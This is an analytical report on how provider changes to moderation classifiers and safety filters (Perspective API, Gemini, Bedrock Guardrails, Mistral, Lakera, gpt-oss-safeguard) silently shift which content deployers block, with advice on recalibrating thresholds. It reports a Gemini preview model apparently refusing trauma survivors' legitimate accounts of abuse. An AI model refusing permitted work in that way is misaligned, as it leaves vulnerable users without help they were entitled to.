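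The paper also describes biases that users could measure but not explain, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data or what instructions they followed. In one case, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A forum with members in both languages and a single threshold of 0.8 would have flagged the English insult but not the Hindi one.

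*Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper and does not measure how far the scores drifted. It acknowledges that Jigsaw published unusually detailed information about its models, so Perspective's faults are better documented than those of closed competitors but were not necessarily worse. Its argument about dependence is still persuasive, because researchers, forums and newspapers could not keep the old classifier.

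### The closure

Jigsaw emailed users about the closure around the start of 2026. qixils (2026) copied the email into *Add Perspective API*, a proposal to add Perspective to a public list of products that Google has shut down. Jigsaw wrote that AI capabilities had evolved, that there was "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and that its mission was changing. It gave its thousands of partners about a year to move, but said it would stop accepting new users and approving larger quotas after about a month.

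Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective API will stay active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not provide direct migration support before or after that date. It mentions "various tools" inspired by Perspective but doesn't recommend one. Jigsaw's one-year notice is about twice as long as the notice OpenAI gave for its old moderation models, but OpenAI named a replacement.

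Jigsaw's claim about falling demand fits what happened at Discourse. Discourse staff had already been recommending a feature that uses a general-purpose language model to review posts. They said it could do everything the plugin did and adapt to each community. After the closure notice, Discourse contacted customers who still used Perspective and directed them to its automated workflows, which can call what it describes as very cheap "Decision models". One forum owner had found Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google language model, inadequate and said that Perspective was effectively the only toxicity tool they had. Someone replied with advice to try a newer Gemini model. None of the participants reported running old posts through both systems to see which decisions changed.

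### Carrying a threshold to another classifier

Moderation API, a company that sells a competing service, tells deployers in *Perspective API ends Dec 31. Here is the drop-in alternative* to "reuse your existing thresholds" because both its service and Perspective API return scores from 0 to 1. Elsewhere on the same page, the company says thresholds can be reused "with minor tuning" and recommends checking the scores against historical data. Checking the scores is much better advice than simply reusing thresholds, because the same threshold can flag very different shares of comments on two services that use the same score range.

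The scores may not even measure the same thing. Perspective's score is meant to reflect the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, while Moderation API describes its threshold as a level of confidence. Suppose 60% of readers would find a comment toxic. Perspective should score it 0.60, but a classifier trained to predict the majority's view could score it 0.95, reflecting high confidence that most readers would find it toxic. A deployer with a threshold of 0.80 would pass the comment under the first classifier and block it under the second, even though both scores are accurate.

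Perspective's scores may also have been poor estimates of how likely a comment was to be toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* calls them uncalibrated and reports that Jigsaw normalised them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. On such a dataset, 80% of comments with an ideal score of 0.80 would be toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of a forum's comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds at that score fall to 4 to 19. Only about 17% of the forum's comments with that score would then be toxic, assuming that its toxic and acceptable comments otherwise resembled those in the dataset. The forum might have learned from experience that 0.80 worked well, but that would not apply to a classifier with a different scale.

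Moderation API's sample code replaces Perspective's toxicity score with a true-or-false field that has a default cut-off of 0.5. A forum that copied the code without changing this setting would lose its old threshold of 0.9.

To keep enforcing the same rule, a deployer has to choose the new threshold by testing it on its own content. The simplest method is to find the threshold at which the new classifier holds the same share of posts as the old one. This keeps the moderators' workload steady but can change which posts they review. A better method is to test thresholds on a sample of posts that people have labelled under the forum's rule. Unitary's *How to select thresholds*, a guide from another moderation company, suggests trying every threshold in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that performs best on a chosen measure. Its default measure is F1, which balances precision and recall, but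 a forum that mainly wants to avoid missing threats should choose one that favours recall. Wikimedia let users of its service ask directly for the threshold that gave 90% recall. Such a request specifies the result the deployer wants and can be repeated when the model changes, although the threshold it returns is only as reliable as the labelled data used to calculate it.

Deployers can still use Perspective to score old posts until the end of December. According to Moderation API, the default limit is one query per second, so a forum could score 10,000 posts in under three hours. Some forums may already have scores, because the Discourse plugin has a mode that scores existing posts and stores the results, and ThemeHouse's *Google Perspective Integration Options* describes a forum add-on that can keep results indefinitely. However, stored scores from different years may come from different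 versions of Perspective, so a fresh run is safer. *Bye Bye Perspective API* provides Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets. After the closure, deployers can use these to see how a new classifier's scale generally differs from Perspective's, but a forum that wants to know which of its own decisions will change has to score its own posts before the service closes.

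## Google's Gemini safety settings after model and filter changes

OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective API only score content, and the deployer's software acts on the score. Google's Gemini API, by contrast, returns answers from Gemini, Google's family of language models, and a safety filter can check both the user's messages and the model's answers. If a user describes an assault, the filter can block the text or the model can refuse to discuss it. The developer's safety settings control only the filter.

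### What the settings control

Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers, lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the filters). The filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. "Block few" blocks only content rated high, "block some" also blocks medium, and "block most" also blocks low. A developer can also turn off the filter for a category. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers these models safe enough for most uses without them.

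These levels are coarser than a numerical threshold. Google sets the boundary between medium and high, so a developer cannot respond to a shift in the ratings by moving a cut-off from 0.80 to 0.74. If a retrained filter moved the recovery forum's relapse post from medium to high, "block few" would start to block it, and the volunteers could allow it again only by turning off blocking for the whole category.

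The ratings also don't measure how serious the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence worse.

Developers cannot turn off some of Gemini's protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for users of its Firebase app-building platform, gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of the harms these protections cover.

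Google has also changed its descriptions of the categories. In a copy of the guide from November 2025, Google defined hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane", and its sexually explicit category covered "references to sexual acts". The current guide limits hate speech to content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes, and limits the sexually explicit category to sexually explicit material. It no longer lists a category for election-related queries. A developer who set hate speech to "block most" in 2025 now has a much narrower rule as written, although Google may have changed the definitions without changing the filter. The older definition of the sexually explicit category would have covered almost any account of a rape, so a developer collecting such accounts had good reason to switch that category off.

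### The redirect of May 2025

On May 6, 2025, Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google releases previews to get feedback before it settles on a stable version. Kilpatrick's (2025) announcement on Google's developer blog, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, mainly promoted the model's better coding. Near the end, he wrote that requests for the previous version, 03-25, would now go to the new model without developers having to do anything.

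From then on, paying developers who asked the Gemini API for the March model got the May model. Google's notice was specific, but it came only with the change, so this was a silent update. OpenAI's August 2023 email had at least arrived a day before the change, and it concerned a name ending in "latest", whereas Google redirected a name that contained a date. On the same day, Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, objected that a model name with a clear date in it could suddenly point to a new model. He had already rushed out an update to his own software to support the new name before reading to the end of Google's post.

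The redirect did not apply everywhere. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer reported on May 7 that the free experimental version of the March model was still answering under its own name. Google later paused free access, citing high demand, but the March model was still available through Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for businesses, according to a user in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, the main forum thread about the redirect. Developers had checked this by sending requests with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, which make output as repeatable as possible, and comparing the text, token counts and word probabilities. On Vertex AI, the March and May previews produced different outputs, while the March preview matched the March experimental version. The post did not include the raw outputs, but Vertex AI also labeled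 its responses with the March model's name. Apparently the same dated name led to different models on two Google services.

Gemini API responses included a field showing which model version had produced them, but developers had to look at the field and realise what it meant. In the main thread, a developer posted a response to a request for 03-25 in which this field contained 05-06. One paying customer spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code before posting a similar response to the thread as a possible bug. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025), another developer asked what would happen to 03-25, which they believed they were using, after receiving an email saying that Google would discontinue 05-06 on June 19. Someone replied that 03-25 had gone weeks earlier.

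Google then redirected the second dated name, 05-06, too. A user in the thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* suspected this because the output of 05-06 had come to resemble the stable version's. Someone who appears to work for Google confirmed that 05-06 now led to gemini-2.5-pro and referred the user to the change log.

### The apps for trauma survivors

On May 8, the technology news site The Register reported that the new model had disrupted apps for survivors of sexual violence. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* summarises what Jack Darcy, a developer and security researcher in Brisbane, told The Register. Darcy was building three apps, VOXHELIX, AUDIOHELIX and VIDEOHELIX, one of which turned survivors' unfiltered accounts into audio and formal documents for use in legal proceedings. He said that therapists, social workers and Australian government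 agencies used the apps, and that some of them had told him they were getting stuck during intake interviews with clients. He also said that users of InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, were now being told that their experiences were too explicit to process.

A developer evidently working on the same project, presumably Darcy or a colleague, appealed to Google in a post on its forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*. The app had its own filtering layer, which survivors could switch off. Before the update, the model had responded to them with "compassion, structure, and clarity", but afterward it refused or produced empty boilerplate, even with every filter disabled. The developer had been negotiating a five-figure monthly contract with Google. The developer blamed the new 05-06 model but did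 not make clear whether the app had called it by name or reached it through the redirect. Either way, the March model was no longer available to the developer through the paid Gemini API.

Darcy asked Google to restore settings based on users' consent. Google told The Register that it was aware of the report but did not explain the cause. The main thread on the redirect was later retitled to say that Google had formally responded after eight days, but that thread was a request for a policy on dated model names, not for a repair to Darcy's apps. In *Please let us use back 03-25 Pro Experimental in Google AI Studio*, someone who appears to work for Google asked users where the March model had done better, but said there were "no plans to reintroduce the previous version". When Google released its next preview in June, it said it had improved the model's style and structure in response to feedback.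 Google does not appear to have announced a fix for the refusals, and it is unclear whether the apps recovered.

### Filter, setting or model

Three changes could have produced what Darcy described. Google could have changed the filter so that it rated more accounts of abuse as unsafe. The filter could have started running even when a developer had switched it off, or the new model could have refused on its own, regardless of the filter. These look the same to the survivor, but a developer can tell them apart in several ways.

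| Explanation | What the API returns | After switching the category off | Same text sent to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google changed the filter | A block, with a reason or error code | The block disappears | Another block, if both models use the same filter |
| The setting no longer works | A block, with a reason or error code | The block remains | An answer only if the setting still works for that model |
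| The new model refuses | An ordinary reply that contains a refusal | The refusal remains | An answer |

The API response is the easiest evidence to collect. Under Google's current rules, when a filter blocks content, the request fails with an error code such as "safety" and the API withholds the content. A refusal by the model arrives as normal text with no such code. The codes are not always informative. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the equivalent guide for Google Cloud, includes an example of a prompt blocked for an "unspecified" reason.

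The developer said that every filter was off. Techzine at one point describes the safety settings as "fully enabled", but this probably means that the developer had set them to allow everything. If the adjustable filters were off, retraining them could not have caused the refusals, because a filter that is off doesn't block anything. The remaining possibilities are that the setting had stopped working, that Google had widened the protections nobody can switch off, or that the model itself generated the refusals.

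The wording of the failures suggests that the model itself was refusing. The developer quoted it as answering "I can't help with that" and complained about hollow boilerplate, whereas a filter would have withheld the reply. However, Techzine reports that the content was blocked automatically, and InnerPiece's users were told that their experiences were too explicit, which sounds more like a filter. That message is weak evidence, since a developer can make an app show any text in response to an error code. One user in the main thread claimed that the filter for sexual content had definitely changed in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, but offered no evidence and did not mention the API.

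For a short time, developers could have tested whether the model or a filter was responsible for refusals, because the free experimental version still gave access to the March model through the same API, presumably with the same filters. They could have sent an invented account of an assault to both models with every safety category off. An answer from the March model and a refusal from the May model would have suggested that the model was responsible, and the API response would have shown whether a filter was involved. Vertex AI was less reliable for this comparison because Google has non-adjustable filters there that block personally identifiable information, and a statement for the police contains many names. None of the developers seems to have reported such a test on this kind of content.

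The most likely explanation is that the new model refused, but neither Google nor the developers established this. Google announced the redirect, and the API responses confirm it. The evidence for the refusals comes from the developer's account and what Darcy told The Register. Forum users often guess wrong about causes. In *Safety settings 2025 Update?*, developers suspected that Google was quietly changing its safety thresholds, until one of them moved his software to another server and found it worked again.

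If the model is refusing, a developer who needs to restore service can try explaining the app's purpose in the instructions sent with each request, or can change models, but only Google can fix an API that ignores a setting. Switching off the sexual content filter tells the API not to block that content, but it does not make the model discuss it. If the May model was refusing, Darcy's settings were working as Google had designed them, and the apps had depended all along on the March model's tendency to answer.

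### What developers had accepted

Google warned in its documentation that preview and experimental models could change or disappear without notice, and even the developer who started the main thread acknowledged this. Others in the thread thought the warning settled the matter. One asked what everyone thought "not for production" had meant, and another argued that preview names routinely move to newer previews because they are experimental. In *Massive Regression*, a product manager for the Gemini API explained that Google launched previews to get early feedback, then improved them until it had a good candidate for general release. On this view, a team that relied on a preview model to help rape survivors prepare statements for the police had taken a risk that Google had plainly described.

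The developer who started the thread replied that a dated name should always refer to the same model, even in a preview. Google had pointed undated preview names to new models before, but as far as the developers knew, it had never done so with a dated one. They asked Google to make such changes only to names ending in "latest". Other users pointed out that Google charged full prices for the preview, offered higher usage limits to those who needed them and used the model in its consumer app, which made it seem less experimental than a preview.

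This argument about naming is reasonable, but a stronger objection is that developers lost the chance to test. Developers who know that a model may change can compare the old and new versions before they switch. The redirect took effect as soon as the new model was announced and removed the old one from the paid API, so a developer who had not kept earlier outputs had nothing to compare with. According to the main thread, the team behind Aider, a coding tool with a widely used benchmark, had found a mistake in its published cost figures for the March model and could not rerun the test to correct them.

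One developer in the thread wrote that they would rather Google had taken the endpoint offline, because they would have known immediately that their app was down instead of spending hours working out why it behaved differently. An outage would have been no easier for someone halfway through describing a rape, but Darcy's team would have known straight away that they needed another model, and they could have tested one before letting survivors use it.

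Developers who knew about Vertex AI could still test the March model there, but Kilpatrick's announcement did not mention this. Google was evidently still able to run the model. It may have been short of computing capacity, as the pause in free access suggests, and keeping two large models running for everyone is expensive. That would be a good reason to withdraw the March model, but it doesn't explain why Google kept sending requests for it to a different one. The preview terms warned developers that a model might change or disappear, which defends the withdrawal much better than the redirect.

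### The AI Studio complaints of 2026

In March 2026, users of AI Studio began to complain about its filtering in the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*. The thread was almost 12 days old around March 23, so it probably began on March 11 or 12. The main complaint was that AI Studio had started to erase complete answers, where it used to stop the model partway through. Many of the users were writing fiction or role-playing, and they reported "Content blocked" messages even for harmless text. One Russian speaker suspected that Russian text was affected most.

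Users reported that full answers were erased after the model wrote them, and that the check also reacted to what they typed into the input box. If their descriptions are accurate, a filter removed the answers, since the model had not refused to write them. Darcy's app probably ran into a model refusal instead.

It is less clear whether Google had made that filter stricter. A user in the same thread quoted Kilpatrick as saying that the safety filters shown in AI Studio were "a very old set", kept as a fallback for early versions of Gemini and no longer applicable in most cases. If the quotation is accurate, users could switch off every filter they could see without affecting the one that was blocking them, even though the settings were unchanged and working. An earlier complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this explanation. In *Safety Settings Error*, a user wrote that the default setting was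 off but that an "external filter" undermined it, and that Google had removed a notice describing that filter as a work in progress.

Around that time, Google had also replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several users complained about the new model's writing and about blocked content in the same post. The new model could have triggered an unchanged filter more often by writing different scenes. To separate the effects of the model and the filter, someone would have had to run the same stored text through the filter before and after the change, but the thread contains only users' impressions and examples.

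Most of the complaints are about AI Studio, and they do not establish whether the API was also affected. A few users mentioned API keys, quotas or a trial of the API, but they did not show that the same filter blocked direct API calls. A developer could check by sending a blocked passage through the API with every adjustable category off and reading the error code. Until someone does, these reports give a deployer whose product uses the API a reason to test, but they are not evidence that filtering in its own product has changed.

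Users wrote that Kilpatrick had asked them for examples but had not responded a month after they supplied them. He later replied in the thread that he did not know "why these were all showing", that he had asked the team to take a look, and that the problem should now be cleaned up. Users thought he meant the display of error messages, and they continued to report blocked content. He did not say whether Google had changed the filter.

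Google gave no explanation, so users looked for one in its terms of service. One noticed that the version of March 23, 2026 described AI Studio and the Gemini API as being for professional or business purposes, "not for consumer use", and concluded that Google had changed the terms in response to the complaints. Another user found the same sentence in the version of December 18, 2025, months before the thread began. Users could check this because Google keeps a public archive of its old terms, but they had no comparable record of its filters.

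## What version numbers cover in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and other hosted filters

Users who suspected Google of changing its filters had no version history to check. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails does have version numbers, and the response to each filtering request includes the number. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Guardrails as part of Bedrock, its platform for language models from many companies. A guardrail is a set of rules that the deployer writes and applies to users' prompts, the models' answers or both. The version number identifies those rules, though a deployer could easily assume that it also identifies the classifier that applies them.

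### Denied topics and content filters

AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that doesn't want its AI assistant to give investment advice. The bank can set this up as a denied topic by supplying a name, a short definition and up to five sample phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?" AWS's suggested definition covers questions and recommendations about allocating funds to generate returns. A customer who asks whether to move some money into a savings account that pays interest is asking a question that fits this definition, although the bank would probably like its assistant to answer. Whether the question is blocked depends on the classifier.

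The bank might want to write an exception for savings accounts, but AWS tells deployers not to put exceptions, examples or instructions in a denied topic's definition. Under the same guidance, the recovery forum's volunteers could describe self-harm methods and encouragement as a denied topic, but could not add that accounts of relapse are welcome. Enforcement of a denied topic therefore depends more on the provider's training than enforcement of a gpt-oss-safeguard policy, in which deployers can spell out their exceptions.

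Content filters work more like Google's safety settings. AWS defines the categories, such as hate, insults, sexual content and violence, and the deployer sets a strength for each. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the classifier rates its confidence that content is harmful as none, low, medium or high. At low strength, the filter blocks only content rated high, and each higher strength adds the next level down. AWS, like Google, sets the boundaries between the levels.

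If a new classifier blocks too much, the deployer can turn down the strength of a content filter, but denied topics have no strength setting. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* response includes a confidence level for each content filter, but for a denied topic it includes only whether the classifier detected it. If an upgrade made the classifier start blocking questions about savings accounts, the bank would have to reword its definition or change its sample phrases without knowing whether this would help.

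### What a numbered version stores

A deployer edits a working draft of the guardrail and saves a numbered version when it is ready for use. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* calls a version a "snapshot of your guardrail" and says deployers can use versions to switch between configurations. "Snapshot" here refers to the deployer's settings, whereas OpenAI uses the word for a dated model. The request format in AWS's *Create a version of a guardrail* has fields for the guardrail's ID and an optional description, but none for choosing a classifier.

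AWS does describe a version as immutable in one context, when a company imposes a single guardrail on all its AWS accounts. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, AWS tells the company to choose a particular version so that the configuration "remains immutable and cannot be modified by member accounts". This stops the company's teams from loosening the rules, but it does not commit AWS to leaving the classifier unchanged.

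AWS's pages on creating, deploying and enforcing versions do not specify whether a version also keeps the classifier unchanged. They consistently describe a version as a saved configuration, which suggests that it doesn't. If it doesn't, then in the notation *f(p, x)*, where the classifier *f* judges content *x* under policy *p*, the version number would cover *p* and the filter strengths, and AWS could still change *f*.

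A deployer's logs also would not show whether AWS had changed the classifier. For each decision, AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails* lists the guardrail's ID, version and owner, and whether the request or the organization invoked it, but it has no field for the classifier. If AWS replaced the classifier, the logs would contain "version 3" before and after, and an auditor might reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

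AWS also provides a test window where deployers can compare two versions of a guardrail. If both versions run on whatever classifier AWS currently uses, this comparison shows the effect of the deployer's own edits but not of a classifier upgrade.

### Safeguard tiers and guardrail profiles

Until June 2025, AWS offered deployers a single set of safeguards in each region. It then introduced two tiers, Classic and Standard, which deployers could choose separately for content filters and denied topics. Existing guardrails stayed on Classic so that their behaviour would not change. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* told deployers that they "decide when and how to adopt new capabilities".

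The choice was between the Classic classifier, which supports English, French and Spanish, and the Standard classifier, which supports more than 60 languages and is meant to cope better with typing errors and attempts to trick the filter. In AWS's own tests, Standard increased recall for denied topics by 32% and balanced accuracy by 18%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (the share of violating content caught) and the share of acceptable content passed. If these increases are in percentage points, Standard caught 32 more of every 100 messages on a denied topic and wrongly blocked about 4 fewer of every 100 acceptable ones. If they are relative increases, the absolute changes would be smaller. AWS gave absolute figures only for Standard across the 14 most common languages, where recall was over 78% and balanced accuracy over 88%.

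A bank that moved its investment rule from the Classic tier to Standard should expect many of the filter's decisions to change. AWS recommended testing both tiers on a representative sample first, which deployers could do because both were available. Contextual grounding, which checks whether source documents support an answer, uses a numerical threshold. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests that deployers who tuned this threshold on Classic might stay there until they have retested it on Standard.

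The Standard tier also requires cross-region inference, so AWS may process a request in a different region from the one that received it. The deployer selects a guardrail profile, which AWS defines as a resource for this routing. But the June 2025 post also described the profiles as useful "for controlling model versioning and future upgrades". If they did control versioning, a deployer could pin the classifier by choosing a profile.

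The available profiles offer no such choice. AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference* lists seven profiles, for the United States, the US government cloud, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region. All seven have the version number v1:0, and AWS describes them only by where requests can go. A deployer in Frankfurt has only one profile available, so it cannot use profiles to stay on an older classifier.

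### The upgrade of November 2025

On November 19, 2025, AWS changed how the Standard tier handles code. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, it upgraded content filters, prompt-attack detection and denied topics "without requiring changes to existing configurations". AWS announced the same day, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025), that the filters now covered harmful content in comments, variable and function names, and text stored inside a program.

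The upgrade is the best evidence of what AWS's version numbers cover. AWS's sample code from June 2025 used the profile us.guardrail.v1:0, which is still the only profile for its ordinary US regions, so the upgrade changed filtering without changing the profile's number. The effect on numbered guardrail versions that deployers had saved before November is less certain. AWS could have meant only that old settings would still be valid, but the more natural reading is that existing guardrails got the new behaviour automatically. A deployer with stored results from October 2025 could check by running the same text through the same version again.

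AWS's *Code domain support* gives examples of what guardrails now detect. In one, a user asks for help finishing a short Python function that extracts "all movies with nudity content", and the filter classifies the request as sexual. A streaming company might need this function for its parental controls. In another, red teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) is a denied topic, and the guardrail blocks a request for help testing a mock settings panel that deliberately reveals nothing. AWS presents both as successful detections but doesn't show how the earlier classifier treated them, so they don't confirm that any verdict changed. Still, a company whose programmers use an AI assistant could have seen requests like these blocked under rules it had not changed.

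Deployers that stayed on the Classic tier may still have seen some changes. AWS also announced that its sensitive information filters would help keep personal data out of code, and it did not limit this to the Standard tier. In one example, the filter detects the name "Jeff" in a comment crediting a program's author. A deployer that blocked all names could have had ordinary code comments trigger its filter on either tier.

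AWS published no error rates with the upgrade. It announced the change publicly on the day it happened, so this was a silent update unless AWS had written to customers beforehand. AWS, too, gives more notice of retirements. On October 30, 2025, it gave customers until April 28, 2026 to move from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a named successor.

There is a good case for upgrading everyone at once. A deployer that blocks hate speech presumably wants to block it in code comments too, and attackers who learned that the filter overlooked code could have kept exploiting that gap against anyone on an old classifier. Deployers could also still use Classic, but it has weaker detection and supports only three languages, and AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* recommends Standard for most uses. The tiers let deployers choose when to move from Classic to Standard,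 but those already on Standard could not choose when to accept the November upgrade.

Those deployers can still monitor the classifier by sending stored text to a guardrail, without paying for a language model's answer. They can also request the full output, which includes filters that detected nothing. A deployer that records the confidence levels each month might notice its borderline messages moving from low to medium before any reach a level that its settings block.

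### Mistral's new classifier and categories

Mistral, a French AI company, includes a number in the name of each moderation model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411* lists the 2411 model as deprecated and recommends moving to mistral-moderation-2603. Judging by the numbers, the models date from November 2024 and March 2026. Deployers can call a model directly and receive raw scores, or they can attach a guardrail with their own thresholds to a chat request. The guardrail also has a version number, which here corresponds to a classifier. The moderation_llm_v1 configuration uses the 2411 model, and moderation_llm_v2 uses 2603.

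A deployer therefore has to edit its own code to get the new classifier, which makes the change hard to miss. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* also describes an optional setting that overrides the default model in a v2 guardrail. Deployers who want to stay on 2603 should probably specify that model in this setting, in case Mistral later makes a newer one the default.

The new model keeps eight of the old model's nine category names. Mistral split the ninth, "Dangerous and Criminal Content", into separate categories for dangerous and criminal content and added one for jailbreaking, for a total of eleven. A threshold set for the old joint category no longer applies to anything, and copying it to the two categories that replaced it would not reproduce the old decisions.

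Suppose the old threshold was 0.30, and the new classifier gives a post 0.20 for dangerous content and 0.20 for criminal content. If these scores were accurate probabilities, the chance that the post belonged to at least one category could be from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on how much the categories overlap. The old classifier might have given the post a joint score of 0.36, which would have blocked it, but separate thresholds of 0.30 would let it through. Lowering both thresholds to 0.20 would catch this post, but would also block posts that scored 0.20 in one category and almost nothing in the other. A deployer that uses the raw scores could combine them in its own software, but a guardrail accepts only one threshold per category.

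The eight remaining thresholds may not enforce policies the same way either, because the model that produces the scores is new. Mistral AI warns in its general guide that custom policies based on scores can need recalibration. In its notice about the old model, it doesn't repeat this warning and only tells deployers to update their v1 configurations to v2. The sample configurations for both versions use thresholds of 0.1 for sexual content and self-harm. A developer could change "v1" to "v2", see that the software still runs, and not check whether the thresholds need recalibration.

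The written definitions also differ. Mistral AI describes the old self-harm category as content that promotes or encourages self-injury, suicide or eating disorders. The new definition also includes detailed methods, slang and "statements of intent". If a member of the recovery forum wrote that she was afraid of what she might do tonight, her post could count as a statement of intent, at a time when she most needed a reply. Mistral may only have shortened the old definition for the deprecated model's page, so the wording alone does not show that the classifier treats such posts differently.

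When a guardrail blocks a request, Mistral AI's response includes the name of the model that made the decision. In Mistral AI's example of a request that passes, the guardrail results include the scores but not the model's name. If a new default model were more lenient, the deployer's records of the additional content it allowed would not show which model had allowed it, although the next blocked request would include the new model's name.

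| | Bedrock Guardrails | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| What the deployer can fix | Topic definitions, filter strengths and tier | Thresholds and a named model |
| What the provider can still change | Classifiers within the Standard tier, as in November 2025 | The default model, if the deployer names none; any model by retiring it |
| Notice of classifier upgrades | No notice period in the guides to versions and tiers | An undated warning about recalibration |
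| Whether the response names the classifier | No, only the guardrail and its version | Yes in the example of a blocked request, no in the example of a passed one |

Mistral's naming is clearly better for a deployer trying to work out why a decision changed. But Mistral can retire version 2411 whenever it chooses, just as OpenAI can retire its dated snapshots. The deprecation notice gives no retirement date for 2411.

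### What a change notice should contain

On January 14, 2026, the AI security company Lakera announced in its changelog that it had updated its moderation models to reduce false positives, "especially in weapons category", improved how its software prepares text for the classifier, and removed common phrases from a whitelist to improve detection. A whitelist normally exempts the phrases on it, so the first change probably leads to fewer flagged messages and the last to more. After the update, a hunting equipment shop's chatbot might block fewer customers, but a phrase they use every day might also have lost its exemption. The entry contains no figures and does not name the phrases, so the shop could not tell which effect was larger.

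Even with a figure for false positives, the shop would still have needed to know how recall for weapons had changed. A provider can reduce false positives by training a better classifier or by making the existing one less sensitive, and the second method also lets more violating content through.

In a useful notice, the provider would tell deployers which classifier is changing, when, and for which categories, languages and settings. It would give the false positive rate and recall for each category before and after the change, and the flip rate in each direction on a test set it describes. It would also explain whether old thresholds still apply and how long deployers can run both classifiers to test the new one on their own content. AWS, Mistral and Lakera each provided some of this.

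| | AWS, new tiers (June 2025) | AWS, code upgrade (November 2025) | Mistral, 2411 to 2603 | Lakera (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new classifiers identified | By tier | No | Yes | No |
| Date given in advance | Not needed, since deployers opted in | No | No shutdown date for the old model | No |
| What is affected | Safeguards and languages | Safeguards, with examples | Categories | One category and an unnamed set of phrases |
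| Error rates | Gains over Classic; absolute recall and balanced accuracy for Standard only | None | None | Direction only |
| Flip rate | None | None | None | None |
| Advice on settings | Test both tiers | No changes required | Change the configuration's name | None |
| Old classifier available for comparison | Yes | No, apart from the Classic tier | Yes, until Mistral shuts it down | Not offered in the entry |

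AWS handled its June 2025 update best, mainly because no deployer had to switch tiers. It didn't publish error rates or flip rates, but this mattered less because deployers could measure their own by sending the same messages through both tiers. These figures matter most when the provider replaces a classifier in place, and neither AWS in November nor Lakera in January published any.

A flip rate on the provider's test set would still be only a rough guide. The bank's customers and the forum's members write about different things, and either deployer could have far more flips than average. But only the provider is certain to have both classifiers, and it could calculate the rate from tests it presumably runs anyway before releasing a new classifier.

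AWS already has most of what it needs to give deployers notice and time to test. It could have released the code upgrade under a new profile, v2:0, and kept v1:0 on the old classifier for a few months. Running both would have required more computing capacity, and deployers who did nothing would have been exposed for longer to harmful content hidden in code. AWS could have reduced that exposure by announcing an end date at the start and moving those deployers automatically on that date.

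## Open-weight policy classifiers: gpt-oss-safeguard and fixed weights

A deployer with its own copy of a classifier's weights can keep using that version even if the provider stops running it. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and use them. Each model classifies content according to a policy the deployer supplies, so the deployer can keep its own copies of the policy and the model, and nobody else can change either.

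### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the new models with classifiers like those behind its moderation endpoint, which must learn the policy from labelled examples because they are never given the written text.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer sends the policy as the system message and the content as the user message. The model writes out its reasoning about the parts of the policy that might apply, then gives a label in the format the policy specifies, such as a bare 0 or 1, or a category with a short explanation.

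OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard in a similar way, the experts' judgments shaped how the model applies a policy, much as annotators' decisions shape an ordinary classifier.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once. An item counted as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy.

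| Model | Items correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

An item counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy, so these figures are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the real per-policy figure could be higher or lower. On two public datasets, the models' F1 scores were between 79% and 83%.

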